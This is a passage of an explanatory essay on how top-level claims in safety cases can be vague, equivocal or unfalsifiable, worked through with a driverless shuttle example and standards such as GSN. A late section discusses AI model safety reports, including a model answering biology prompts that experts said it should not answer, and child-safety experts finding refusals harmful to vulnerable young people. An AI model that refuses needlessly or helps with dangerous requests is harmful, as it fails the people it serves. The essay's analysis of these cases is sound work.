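# Vague, Equivocal and Unfalsifiable Top-Level Claims in Safety Cases

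## What a safety case claims, and three ways the claim can fail

In a safety case, engineers set out their reasons and evidence for believing that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular environment. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft, oil platforms, medical devices and weapons. The practice grew out of disasters such as the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 (Hawkins, 2025, *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*). Before safety cases, regulators mostly relied on detailed rules, such as construction codes, and an operator could claim safety by obeying them. With a safety case, the operator has to convince somebody else that the system is safe. Developers of the most capable AI models have recently begun to use safety cases too.

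Every safety case has a top-level claim, which the rest of the argument is meant to support. Often this claim is little more than a phrase like "acceptably safe to operate". Such a phrase may have no definite meaning, change its meaning further down the argument, or be compatible with anything that could happen. Fixing one of these faults can leave the others in place.

### Argument, evidence and the people involved

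In *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, Kelly (2003) defines the job of a safety case as showing, clearly and in a way that stands up to challenge, why a system is "acceptably safe to operate" in a given context. Later writers, including Hawkins, have kept this definition. The word "acceptably" is there because nobody can achieve absolute safety, and "context" because almost anything, even a house brick (Kelly's example), is dangerous if people use it wrongly. Kelly divides a safety case into safety requirements, evidence, and the argument that connects them. In the cases he had reviewed, people neglected the argument. They supplied hundreds of pages of fault trees and failure tables and left the reader to guess how these bore on safety.

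The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) describes how one large organisation divides responsibility for a safety case. A contractor often writes the case, but the project official formally responsible for safety owns it. The safety case is the whole body of argument and evidence, and the safety case report summarises it at a given moment. Only the report is circulated for signature. A project safety committee reviews it, along with an independent safety auditor if the project has one. The responsible official then authorises it, which means accepting the risk. For land systems, the duty holder, who answers for the equipment in use, also signs. Some systems also need a regulator's approval, but the project remains responsible. The ministry accepts "not safe enough" as a valid conclusion of a safety case, and it wants people to keep trying to refute the argument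 for as long as the system exists.

The basic vocabulary of risk comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide by two international standards bodies for people who draft standards. Harm is injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Residual risk is what remains after protective measures are in place. A risk is tolerable if people accept its level in a given context, based on the current values of their society. Safety is freedom from intolerable risk, so a safe product can still hurt someone.

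In these definitions, "safe" depends on "tolerable", and "tolerable" depends on a society's values, which testing cannot measure. The guide treats "acceptable" and "tolerable" as synonyms, so replacing one with the other does not remove this dependence. It also advises drafters to drop "safe" wherever the word adds no information, and to write "slip resistant floor-covering" instead of "safe floor-covering". OPSS, the British product safety regulator, publishes its own lexicon because organisations define even basic terms such as "risk", "hazard" and "harm" in several ways.

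### A driverless shuttle

Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle bus on a fixed route through a town, from the railway station past a school to the hospital. The top-level claim of its safety case is "the shuttle is acceptably safe to operate".

The setting is realistic because the UK government's *Self-driving vehicle pilot scheme* (2026) covers vehicles without a safety driver on the roads of Great Britain. Under the government's *Interacting with self-driving vehicles*, applicants must provide evidence about the vehicle, the safety case, the safety management system and the operator.

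Engineers often draw such an argument in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). The rules are in the *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), published by the Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), a British association. A minimal tree for the shuttle has a rectangle at the top, the symbol for a claim, which reads "the shuttle is acceptably safe to operate". A context box beside it refers to the design document, to identify the vehicle. Below the rectangle is a parallelogram, the symbol for a strategy, which reads "argue over each identified hazard". A context box beside the strategy refers to the hazard log, and an oval marked "A" holds the assumption that the log lists every credible hazard. Below the strategy are two more claims: "the risk of hitting a pedestrian is adequately addressed" and "the risk of passengers falling under hard braking is adequately addressed". Under each claim,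 a circle refers to the evidence, which is a test-track report for pedestrians and braking measurements for falls. Solid arrowheads mark support and hollow ones mark context.

The author of such a tree asserts that the two lower claims, if true, are enough to establish the top one. SCSC states explicitly that drawing the tree does not make that so. Safety arguments are also mostly inductive, so true premises make the conclusion probable but not certain. A reader still has to judge whether the two hazards are the only ones that matter, and whether a system with both "adequately addressed" is "acceptably safe".

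### Vague, equivocal and unfalsifiable

A claim is vague if its terms leave unsettled whether it is true even when all the facts are known. Suppose that everyone in the town knew the shuttle's whole future, including that it will cause on average one minor injury every two years and one death every 400 years. The operator says the shuttle is acceptably safe, and a parent at the school says it is not. Another million kilometres of testing would not bring them closer to agreement, because they already agree about every fact.

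The shuttle's claim is also underspecified, which is a more ordinary fault. It omits whose safety is in question, over what period and in what weather. The operator could fix this by adding those details, but a more specific claim, such as "the risk to cyclists in dry weather is low", would still be vague because of the word "low".

Equivocation is the use of one word in two senses within an argument, so that the conclusion seems to follow when it does not. The town's residents read "safe" in the top claim as "unlikely to hurt anyone". Suppose a claim further down the tree says that the shuttle "responds safely to faults", meaning that it stops when a component fails. Engineers disconnect each sensor in turn, the shuttle stops every time, and the lower claim is true. But a shuttle with every component working can still fail to recognise a child who steps out from behind a parked van, and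 the tests don't cover that. The lower claim seems to support the top claim only because both use a form of the word "safe". SCSC warns about a similar problem with the word "software". An author may claim something about all the software but support it with an argument about the application software alone, leaving the operating system uncovered.

Suppose that in its second month the shuttle knocks down a cyclist. The operator replies that the collision was part of the residual risk the safety case always allowed for. After another collision, the operator explains that low sun had put the shuttle outside its intended operating conditions, so the event does not count. Each reply might be correct on its own, since a small risk is compatible with one collision and perhaps with two. But the operator cites a year without collisions in its annual report as proof of safety, and has never named a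 number of collisions, or any other finding, that would make it withdraw the claim. A claim is unfalsifiable if no obtainable observation would count against it. The operator's replies are immunizing moves, which are reinterpretations that protect a claim from the evidence. Anyone following the Ministry of Defence's instruction to try to refute this safety case would have no counterevidence to look for.

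The faults often occur together, because an undefined word is easy to reinterpret after an accident, but one can occur without another. A claim as vague as "the shuttle is acceptably safe" would still be plainly false if the shuttle killed a passenger every week. A safety case can equivocate between two definitions that are each exact. A claim with a number in it, such as "fewer than one injury per million kilometres", becomes unfalsifiable if the operator decides after each injury whether it counts.

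### What depends on the wording

The top-level claim determines what counts as evidence. Hawkins illustrates this with an insulin pump whose top-level claim is that it is "adequately safe for routine use". A context box defines "adequately safe" to mean that the risk from every hazard is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), a British legal test. Because the definition is about hazards, the argument addresses low blood sugar, high blood sugar and infection in turn. If the claim had been that the pump harms fewer patients than the model it replaces, the engineers would have needed injury records for both pumps. Similarly, until somebody defines "acceptably safe" for the shuttle, nobody can say whether the test-track report is the right sort of evidence, or how much of it would be enough.

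The wording of the top-level claim also determines what the decision-maker believes somebody has shown. According to slides from the security company NCC Group (2024), a safety case is meant to support a decision on whether to deploy a system, and the evaluator finishes with a summary judgement, such as that the system is "adequately safe". The Ministry of Defence expects the person who approves a report to want a concise summary and a regulator to want the technical detail. So the person with the most authority may well read the top-level claim and not much else.

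The distance can be even greater for a driverless bus. Under the UK government's *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), if a town's buses are run under a franchising scheme, the franchising body must consent before a bus-like service can start. It has six weeks to decide, and silence counts as consent. Two national agencies assess whether the vehicle can drive itself safely. The franchising body has no duty to do so, and its beliefs about the shuttle's safety will mostly come from other people's conclusions.

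The UK Ministry of Defence's *Goal Structuring Notation and Claim Trees* rates "System X is acceptably safe" as weaker than a claim that the system is acceptably safe to operate within a stated operating concept. The shuttle's claim has the weaker form. The operator could easily improve it by naming the route, the hours and the weather, but "acceptably safe" would still be vague.

Kelly would probably say that the worry is overdone. He writes that acceptable safety is rarely "a completely undefined concept". Particular industries have defined it for particular classes of system through detailed requirements, development codes or principles of assessment. His example is a British defence standard with many requirements for safety-critical software. If he is right, the phrase in the top-level claim is shorthand for such a definition, and a reader in the industry knows which standard to look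 up.

The SCSC standard, to which both Kelly and Hawkins contributed, gives the example of an industrial press that is "acceptably safe to operate" in a certain plant. Context boxes explain the press, its operation and the plant, but not "acceptably safe", which the supporting argument is supposed to define. Hawkins instead defined his pump's safety in a box at the start. Three sources from the same tradition therefore put the meaning in different places, one in the industry's standards, one in the argument below the claim, and one in a note beside it.

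Driverless vehicles are a fair test of Kelly's point because the industry is young. Aurora, an American company that develops self-driving trucks, has a top-level claim close to the shuttle's. Its *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) gives the claim as "Our Self-Driving Vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads." Aurora expects people to ask what that means, and answers by dividing the claim into five principles, which require its vehicles to be proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy. None of the five states how much risk is acceptable, and the last is partly about winning the trust of the public and of regulators, which is separate from protecting people from harm. A threshold could in principle appear in the more detailed claims below them. Evidence is needed to show whether industry standards usually supply a meaning,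 and whether that meaning is definite enough to settle the claim.

### The kinds of evidence

No experiment answers this question. *Safety Cases*, by Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, found very little systematic research even on whether safety cases make systems safer. Few cases are public, companies cannot easily share their data, and nobody will pay to build the same system twice for comparison. The evidence on top-level claims is therefore of several kinds, each with its own limits.

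Logical analysis can show that a conclusion does not follow or that a claim excludes nothing, but not how often engineers make these mistakes. Court rulings are stronger evidence of what a phrase means than most commentary, because a judge has to decide whether a real defendant met the test, but a ruling binds only within its own body of law. Standards record the meanings a profession has agreed on, which may differ from what its members do in practice. Data from systems in operation can count against a numerical claim if the system runs for long enough, but are of little use against a claim without a number.

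Reviews of real safety cases are the best evidence of how common the faults are, but reviewers see only the cases they are allowed to see. Public inquiries examine a single case in more depth than any reviewer does. However, they begin with an accident, so they reveal little about badly worded cases where nothing went wrong. AI developers' published claims show what the companies are willing to commit to in public, but reveal much less about the standard they apply in private when they decide to release a model.

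## When "acceptably safe" has no definite meaning

The shuttle's operator and the parent at the school could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether the shuttle is acceptably safe. Four separate faults can cause this kind of disagreement, and each needs a different repair, but people tend to call them all "vagueness".

### Four faults

A vague claim has borderline cases. "The shuttle brakes in a timely way" is clearly true if the brakes come on a fifth of a second after a child steps out, and clearly false if they take five seconds. At one second, reviewers could call it true or false without making a mistake. SCSC lists 14 words, including "timely", "appropriate", "effective" and "normal", that it considers essentially meaningless until the author defines them in verifiable terms. "Safe" and "acceptable" are not on the list, although "acceptable" seems no more definite than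 "appropriate".

An ambiguous claim has several meanings, each of which may be precise. SCSC gives the example of a warning light that "shall flash momentarily". A British engineer expects one short flash, and an American expects the light to start flashing in a moment. The word "acceptably" is also ambiguous, because it can describe either the risk (low enough) or the evidence (strong enough). Hawkins says that "adequately" qualifies the claim about his insulin pump. He builds on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument, in which a qualifier expresses how probable the conclusion is, but his definition of "adequately safe" concerns only the reduction of risk. A reviewer who suspects that the shuttle is very safe, but has seen only a week of tests, could call it acceptably safe in terms of risk but not in terms of evidence.

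An underspecified claim omits a detail needed to judge whether it is true. For example, "The shuttle will injure fewer than three people" contains no obviously vague word, but it gives no period, so it could be true of the first month and false of the first ten years. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in a British vocabulary for automated vehicles, addresses part of this problem by requiring a specific application and operating environment. An author who follows this definition will name the route and the weather, but may not name the period or the people at risk.

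"Acceptable" is defined circularly if it means "accepted by whoever approves the system". Suppose the shuttle's safety plan defines it this way. The agency reads the safety case to decide whether to approve the shuttle, but the top-level claim will be true if the agency approves it. The definition of safety in the main road-vehicle standards raises a similar worry. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2022), a joint international standard for assurance cases (the broader category that includes safety cases), gives a sample claim that is close to circular: "All hazards are considered appropriately managed by safety panel." Reading the panel's minutes would be enough to check this claim. If the panel consists of independent experts, their opinion is some evidence about the hazards. If the panel is the body that has to approve the system, it learns nothing from the claim.

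### A test with two reviewers

A simple test catches most of these faults. A claim has no definite meaning if two competent reviewers could know every relevant fact about the system, including its whole future, and still disagree about whether the claim is true without either making a mistake.

Two inspectors who trained in the same office may agree about every shuttle they see, even if the safety case doesn't define "acceptably safe", because they share an unwritten threshold. Kelly may have this in mind when he says that industries usually know what they mean by acceptable safety. But a third inspector from another industry could reject the same shuttle, and nothing in the safety case would show who was right.

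The test only establishes whether a claim has a definite meaning. A claim that allows ten deaths a year passes. A circular claim also passes if both reviewers take it literally, because they can check whether the agency signed. For a claim to be evaluable, it must also be possible, in principle, to check it without knowing the outcome of the decision it supports.

### What an evaluable claim states

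The vocabulary part of the same series, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2025), defines a claim as a true-false statement about limits on the value of an "unambiguously defined property" and on the uncertainty about that value, for a certain duration and under stated conditions. NIST, the American standards agency, has an older version of this definition in its glossary. "The shuttle is acceptably safe" is not yet a claim by this definition, because nobody has defined the property.

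For safety, it helps to divide the property further, into the harm and the people exposed to it. The operator then has seven things to state:

| What the claim must state | An example for the shuttle |
|---|---|
| System and version | The shuttle with software release 3.1 |
| Harm | Any injury that needs medical treatment |
| People exposed | Pedestrians and cyclists |
| Environment | The route from the station to the hospital, in daylight |
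| Period | The two years after approval |
| Threshold | Fewer than 3 injuries per 100,000 km |
| Required confidence | 95% |

If any row is missing, reviewers can disagree again. For instance, without the version row, the operator could install new software overnight and still make the same claim.

Suppose that release 3.1 drove 150,000 km on this route in a trial. It injured no pedestrians or cyclists, but nine passengers needed treatment after falling during hard braking. (The numbers are invented, and the threshold is far too lenient for a real bus, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) A rate of exactly 3 injuries per 100,000 km would produce an average of 4.5 injuries over that distance. If injuries occur independently at a steady rate, the chance of none would be about 1%. The trial therefore supports the claim in the table with more than the required 95% confidence, provided that the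 next two years resemble the trial.

Replacing "pedestrians and cyclists" with "passengers", while keeping every other row the same, makes the same trial good evidence that the claim is false, because the chance of nine or more injuries at the threshold rate would be only about 4%. Both are natural readings of "acceptably safe". A school would probably take the phrase to be about pedestrians, and a hospital whose patients ride the shuttle would take it to be about passengers.

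The required confidence can also change the verdict. Suppose the threshold for pedestrians and cyclists were 1 injury per 100,000 km. A shuttle with exactly that injury rate would have about a 22% chance of completing the trial without injuring anyone, so the trial would be too short to establish the claim at 95% confidence, even though the shuttle hit nobody.

The word "acceptably" states no limit, so each reader has to supply one. A claim can be definite enough to test without containing a number, as in "Every door opens by hand from the inside when the power fails". ISO/IEC/IEEE also allow gradual limits, such as probability distributions, which a reader can still apply because the author has written them down.

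### Definitions that nobody wrote

Specialists know that "acceptably safe" needs a definition, and some have written arguments that refer to one without giving it. In *Safety Case Notations* (2008), Holloway tried five ways of writing a safety argument in text instead of diagrams. His prose version begins "The control system is acceptably safe, given a definition of acceptably safe", but none of the five versions contains that definition.

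Further down, the argument sets exact limits. The yearly probability of a catastrophic hazard has to be below one in a million, and that of a major hazard below one in a thousand. Holloway left the definition of "acceptably safe" as a placeholder, which did no harm because he was comparing notations, but one of his versions shows how it affects the argument. That version is laid out like a school geometry proof, with a reason beside each step. It lists the definition among the givens, but the step that concludes "control system is acceptably safe" cites only the handling of the hazards and the quality of the software process. Holloway cites the numerical limits at the steps that need them, but he could hardly have used the empty definition in the same way.

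The numerical limits apply to individual hazards, not to their combined risk. A system with a thousand independent catastrophic hazards, each just under the limit, could satisfy every lower claim and still suffer a catastrophe about once in a thousand years. Without a definition of "acceptably safe", a reviewer could not determine whether that rate is acceptable.

Cassano, Maibaum and Grigorova, in *Towards Making Safety Case Arguments Explicit, Precise, and Well Founded* (2021), want to give safety arguments a proper logical basis. They object that notations such as GSN have no well-founded semantics, meaning no exact rules for what a diagram asserts. They expressly set aside what "safe" means as a separate issue. This division of labour is reasonable, because logicians can study whether a conclusion follows without knowing what its words mean. But someone who has to approve a system needs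 to know both. Given a flawless derivation of "the shuttle is acceptably safe", the franchising body would still not know what that conclusion means.

### When the definition is somewhere else

A safety engineer might answer that nobody should read the top-level claim by itself. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) keeps the phrase "acceptably safe" even for the most capable AI models, but treats choosing an acceptable level of risk as a step in risk management, which should inform the safety case. Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues describe defining "adequately" addressed for each hazard, and then identifying the evidence, as best practice. If the shuttle's safety case gave a maximum injury rate for each hazard and for all of them together, its short top-level claim would be a harmless abbreviation.

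This defence works if the definition exists and reviewers can apply it. Graydon (2014), in *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context*, quotes an example from Kelly's thesis that meets both conditions, where "sufficient" means that a platform meets a target failure rate of one in a million per flight hour. He also reprints an early diagram of the insulin pump argument, where a context box refers to a definition of "adequately safe" that the diagram does not contain. The later version by Hawkins supplies a definition, the ALARP test, but two reviewers who knew everything about the pump could still disagree about whether one more alarm was reasonably practicable, unless the law or official guidance settled the question.

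A term may remain vague even if the safety case refers to a good definition of it. According to Graydon, the rules of GSN don't make clear whether a context box that refers to a document fixes the meaning of a term in the claim or only tells readers where to find background. If the shuttle's context box refers to the company's 60-page risk policy only as background, readers may take any sentence of the policy as the definition of "acceptably safe", or none.

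The rules for assurance cases also contain a loophole. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard requires each term to have an unambiguous definition, be an explicitly declared parameter, or be "generally accepted". The phrase "acceptably safe" is generally accepted, so an author could say that it needs no definition.

Taken literally, SCSC's advice to let the supporting argument define "safe" would make it impossible for the argument to fail. If the lower claims define "safe", they also establish it, and a reviewer who points out a missing hazard is only asking for another definition. SCSC probably does not intend this, because it also tells reviewers to check whether an argument covers its conclusion, which makes sense only if the conclusion has a meaning independent of the argument.

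When the evidence falls short, SCSC advises authors to weaken the lowest claim and then revise the claims above it to match. If the top-level claim were "fewer than 3 injuries per 100,000 km", readers would see the number change, but "acceptably safe" can come to mean something weaker without any change in wording.

SCSC's own example of an industrial press shows that the lower-level claims in a safety case may do little to define "acceptably safe". The press is "acceptably safe" partly because the danger of trapped hands is "sufficiently mitigated". The danger is sufficiently mitigated because a safety cage surrounds the drive belts, and an inspection report supports the claim that the design provides "adequate protection features". A reader who follows this branch to find out what "acceptably" means finds only "sufficiently" and then "adequate". In a parallel branch, the claim is that the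 press complies with machinery regulations and a technical standard, which might set a definite threshold.

### Acceptability as a value judgement

Another defence of leaving the phrase open is that engineers have no right to settle its meaning alone. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, calls the acceptability of risk a social notion, not a technical one. He asks to whom a risk is acceptable, and given what other considerations. He wants the people affected, or representatives they trust, such as regulators, to take part in the decision.

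For the shuttle, the answer to "given what else" could decide whether the risk is acceptable. Patients who have no other way to reach the hospital might accept a risk of falls that they would reject if an ordinary bus ran along the same route. A threshold that the operator invents in private is not legitimate just because it is a number.

This is a good argument about who should choose the threshold, but it does not follow that the claim should lack one. Kaas and Habli, in *AI and Ethics*, argue that people make the value judgement when they set the safety requirements and the threshold for "safe enough". The later claim that a system is safe enough is descriptive, and means that the system meets them. For example, once people have judged how strong a lift's cables must be, whether the cables are that strong is a matter of fact. On this account, the shuttle's operator has made the descriptive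 claim before anyone has made the value judgement, so the claim does not yet describe anything.

If the town has not set a threshold for "acceptably safe", the engineers will use one of their own, perhaps without noticing, because somebody has to decide when to stop testing and whether to fit another sensor. The public will then have no stated threshold to object to.

Habli gives an example of how an argument could make room for public judgement. Its top-level claim is that the benefits, the tolerable residual risk and the tolerable limits on people's autonomy are distributed equitably among everyone affected. "Tolerable" and "equitable" are at least as vague as "acceptable", but whoever writes the argument has to list who benefits and who bears the risk, so the hospital's patients could at least check whether they were included.

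Acceptability may depend so heavily on benefits and alternatives that nobody can fix a threshold in advance. A council may reasonably want to compare the shuttle's risk with that of the existing bus before deciding. In that case, the engineers should leave out the word "acceptably". They could report the injury rates for passengers and for pedestrians, with the uncertainty of each, and let the council decide whether to accept them.

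## When "safe" changes meaning between levels of the argument

Nine passengers fell during the shuttle's trial because it braked hard, and its braking software may have worked as specified every time. A claim that the braking software is "safe", meaning that it works as specified, could therefore be true while the shuttle still injures people. Even if the operator defined "acceptably safe" precisely in the top-level claim, "safe" could have a different meaning further down the tree.

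### Three meanings in one argument

In the shuttle's safety case, "safe" could mean any of the following, depending on the level:

- T (top): the total risk that the shuttle poses to people is tolerable.
- H (middle): the planned treatment for every hazard in the hazard log is in place and works as planned.
- C (bottom): every component meets its specification.

An author who uses "safe" for all three meanings can write "the components are safe, so the hazards are safely controlled, so the shuttle is safe", which sounds too obvious to need checking. When the definitions are written out, these become three different claims, and the argument is "C, therefore H, therefore T". Neither step is valid without bridging premises that connect one meaning to the next.

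| Step | Bridging premise | How it could be false for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| C to H | Adequate specifications: they require everything that the treatments depend on | The braking specification covers only dry roads |
| C to H | No harmful interactions: components that each meet their specification do not defeat a treatment when they run together | The detection software sets off hard braking when nobody is in the way |
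| H to T | Complete hazard list: every hazard that matters is in the log | Nobody thought of a coat caught in a closing door |
| H to T | Effective treatments: the risks that remain, added together, are tolerable | Notices asking passengers to hold on make little difference |

Suppose the plan for reducing passenger falls is to brake gently unless a person is in the shuttle's path. The detection software has to report a person whenever it estimates at least a 10% probability that one is there, because missing a child would be far worse than a false alarm. The braking software has to apply full braking within 0.2 seconds of any such report. A bus shelter near the school has a life-size poster of a footballer. The detection software reports the poster as a person, the braking software applies full braking, and a standing passenger falls.

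Both pieces of software met their specifications, so C is true. H is false, because the shuttle now brakes hard when nobody is there. The argument went wrong at the step from C to H, where the author wrote that the detection and braking software were "safe" and concluded that the risk of falls was "safely controlled". The missing premise was that the two would not interact harmfully. (An engineer might prefer to call the braking specification inadequate. Either way, nobody had stated the premise, so nobody had tested it.)

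A reader who doesn't notice a premise in effect treats it as certain. Suppose a reviewer has perfect evidence that every component meets its specification, and is 90% sure of each of the four bridging premises. If the premises are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. A reviewer who saw the word "safe" at every level and missed the premises would be much more confident than that.

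Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, uses a driving example to show why specifications may be inadequate. An automated vehicle that has to move into the appropriate lane before a turn could do so by cutting in front of a cyclist. A separate safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user travelling at a legal speed accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 m/s². Khlaaf objects that AI developers often equate safety with a system doing what they intended, although the intended behaviour may itself be harmful.

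A similar mistake can occur even if "safe" keeps the same meaning. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, by Greenwell, Knight and colleagues, examines a preliminary safety argument for European airspace that was made region by region. The argument did not cover handovers of aircraft between controllers in neighbouring regions. The paper calls this fallacious composition and lists it separately from equivocation. Defining "safe" more carefully would not have repaired the argument, because the gap was in the step from the individual regions to the whole airspace.

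### Leveson on reliability and safety

Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics at MIT, has criticised the inference from working components to a safe system. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that reliability and safety are different properties and sometimes conflict. Her earlier book, *Engineering a Safer World*, defines reliability as the probability that something satisfies its specified behavioural requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are unplanned and unacceptable losses. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes were still reliable, because nobody designed them to stop a car in that distance.

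One of Leveson's examples is the crash of an Airbus A320 at Warsaw. According to Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, the Lufthansa aircraft landed in a thunderstorm on 14 September 1993, overran the runway and went over an earth bank, and two people died. Leveson explains that the crew tried to slow down with reverse thrust, but the software blocked it. Reverse thrust is dangerous in the air, so the engineers had allowed it only when certain conditions indicated a landing. In that storm, those conditions did not hold even though the aircraft was on the ground. The software worked as specified, but the specification was inadequate for the weather.

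Leveson concludes in her book that "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety," and this holds even for a whole system. Her counterexample is a chemical plant that produces its chemicals very reliably while polluting the surrounding area. Conversely, a shuttle that stays in the depot whenever there is fog is an unreliable bus service, but it won't hit anyone in fog.

An engineer could correctly reply that the plant's specification should have prohibited pollution, and that a plant that reliably met such a specification would not have polluted. Leveson herself describes engineers as specifying safety constraints alongside other requirements. But the reply depends on the specification being adequate, which is one of the bridging premises. Leveson thinks this has become harder to establish because modern systems have too many possible states to test them all before use.

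Component tests still matter under her argument. They are the evidence for C, and a shuttle whose brakes often failed would hurt people. But they can't establish T without the premises that connect C to T.

### Design, operation and averages

"Safe" can also change in meaning from "safe as designed" to "safe as operated". *Engineering a Safer World* includes the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge in 1987, killing 193 people, after sailing with its bow doors open. The crewman who normally closed the doors was asleep in his cabin. The captain could not see them from the wheelhouse, and no indicator light showed their position. An argument that the ferry was safe with its doors shut would have needed the further premise that the crew always shut them to show that it was safe in operation. Hawkins wants safety cases to contain separate operational arguments,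 explicitly linked to the design claims that depend on them, but finds little guidance on how to write them.

The meaning can also shift from "safe on average" to "safe for each group". Suppose the town decides that one injury per 100,000 passenger trips is tolerable. On the shuttle, 95% of trips are by people who are steady on their feet, whose injury rate is 0.5 per 100,000. The other 5% are by hospital patients with walking frames, whose rate is 8. The average is 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 8, or about 0.9, so the shuttle meets the town's limit even though the patients' rate is eight times that limit. The town may have good reasons to care about the average. But if the hospital then reads in the safety case that the shuttle is "safe", it will probably assume that the shuttle is safe for its patients.

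### Refusing requests and posing no catastrophic risk

For AI models, "safe" can mean that a model refuses harmful requests, or that releasing it does not create a risk of catastrophe. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework*, an Amazon report by Krishna, Memelli and colleagues (2026), uses both meanings. In one test, Nova 2.0 Lite had to recognise chemicals from pictures of their structure, answer harmless questions about them and refuse dangerous ones. The report says it has "a stronger safety posture regarding dangerous queries" than an earlier model, Nova Premier. The report also concludes that Nova 2.0 Lite is "safe for public release", meaning that it stays below the thresholds in Amazon's framework. For example, it must not enable a non-expert to reliably produce and deploy a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

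Krishna and colleagues base the conclusion on both the refusals and an independent study with nearly 800 participants, which placed the model below the overall weapons threshold. However, the study also found that the model gave meaningful help with planning radiological attacks, and Amazon responded with more filters and monitoring. A reader who takes "safe" to mean that the model gives no such help has to assume that the new filters work, and the report does not describe a repeat of the study to check this.

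A model can be safe in one of these senses but not the other. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which outside experts gave the model 120 prompts about biology. It answered 78 directly, including 44 that the experts had marked as ones it definitely should not answer. The experts concluded that the model had a capability that was necessary, but not sufficient, for crossing the biological threshold. Amazon called this model "safe for public release" too, although it had done badly at refusing harmful requests.

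Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) assesses behaviour and risk separately. It says Claude Mythos Preview appears to be the best-aligned model the company had released, yet rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". It explains that the risk is higher because the model is more capable and works more autonomously. Both findings can be true because harm requires the model both to attempt something harmful and to succeed. If a new model made half as many attempts, but each was three times as likely to succeed, successful attempts would be 50% more common.

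Refusing a request may not protect the person who made it. The child-safety experts in *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) consistently considered refusals harmful to young people in vulnerable situations, because the chatbot missed an opportunity to support them. They would disagree with an evaluator who counted every refusal as a success.

### The substitution test

A reviewer can find a shift in meaning by replacing "safe" at each level with its full definition. At each step, the reviewer asks whether someone could accept the lower claim and reject the higher one without contradicting themselves. If so, that person's reason for rejecting the higher claim points to the missing premise.

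Hawkins's insulin pump example suits the test because he defines his terms. With his definitions substituted, the top-level claim becomes roughly "For the pump described in the design document, as shipped to wholesalers and used according to the user's guide, the risk from all hazards is as low as reasonably practicable." The argument below it covers the hazards listed in the hazard log, so it needs the premise that the log is complete. That premise is easy to miss in the original wording, which has "adequately safe" in the claim and "adequately addressed" in the argument below.

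The substitution also shows that the claim is about the pump as shipped, whereas a patient might want to know whether it is safe after three years on a bedside table. Hawkins knows such gaps exist. He requires a safety case to show that its authors have identified all the hazards, and his method has them look for challenges to each level before they develop the next.

If the author has given no definition to substitute, the fault is vagueness, which the previous section covers. The test gives reviewers a bridging premise to investigate, preferably as a separate claim with its own evidence, but it can't show whether that premise is true.

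### When a change of meaning is legitimate

Every safety case has to move from claims about people and injuries to claims about sensors and brakes, so the meaning of "safe" has to change somewhere. The change is a legitimate refinement if the author argues that the lower claim implies the higher one.

Suppose the higher claim is that the shuttle, travelling at 25 km/h on a dry, level road, will stop before hitting a person who steps out 15 metres ahead. The lower claim is that the brakes take effect within 0.5 seconds of the person stepping out and then slow the shuttle by at least 3 metres per second squared. The shuttle covers about 3.5 metres in the first half second and needs another 8 metres to stop. The total of 11.5 metres is less than 15, so the lower claim implies the higher one.

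The lower claim doesn't mention injuries, but arithmetic that anyone can check connects it to them. Readers can also see that the arithmetic doesn't cover a person who steps out 10 metres ahead, an icy road or a standing passenger. If the author had written only "the brakes respond safely, so pedestrians are safe", readers could not have seen these limits.

### Shorthand among experts

Engineers may find it pedantic to write out every definition of "safe", which would lengthen an already long document. When a colleague calls the braking software safe, they know this means the software meets its specification, and nobody on the team thinks it settles whether the shuttle should carry passengers.

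The shorthand may once have been fairly accurate. Leveson suspects that people confuse reliability with safety because, until recently, reliability was often a reasonable substitute. Most accidents involved component failures, so more reliable components made systems safer. But a shorthand that was accurate for an older, simpler system can stay in use after its premises have become false.

Experts may also agree less than they think. In the study by Greenwell and colleagues, the two reviewers of one real safety case each found two passages with ambiguous or misleading language, but no passage was found by both. This is weak evidence, because the reviewers were not specialists in air traffic. Ladkin's analysis of the A320's flight crew manual is stronger evidence. He found its description of the braking system ambiguous and incomplete, even though its readers are pilots, who are experts.

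The shuttle's engineers could test their shorthand in an afternoon by having two of them separately write out what "safe" means in each box of the tree and which premises connect the boxes. If their answers match, the shorthand is probably harmless within the team, and they can attach the answers for the franchising body, which is outside the team.

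## Safety claims that no evidence could refute

Even if the shuttle's engineers agree on what "safe" means at every level of the argument, nobody can find out whether the top-level claim is true unless some observation would count against it. The operator who explained away two collisions had never named such an observation, so could have explained away a third.

### Popper and the trouble with probabilities

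The philosopher Karl Popper argued that a scientific theory has to rule something out. "All swans are white" is falsifiable because a single black swan refutes it, although no number of white swans can prove it. Sandom (2011), in *Safety Assurance*, applies this idea to safety claims, which he wants engineers to treat as hypotheses until they have tried hard to prove them false. Otherwise, people who start from the claim that a system is safe will look for evidence that supports it.

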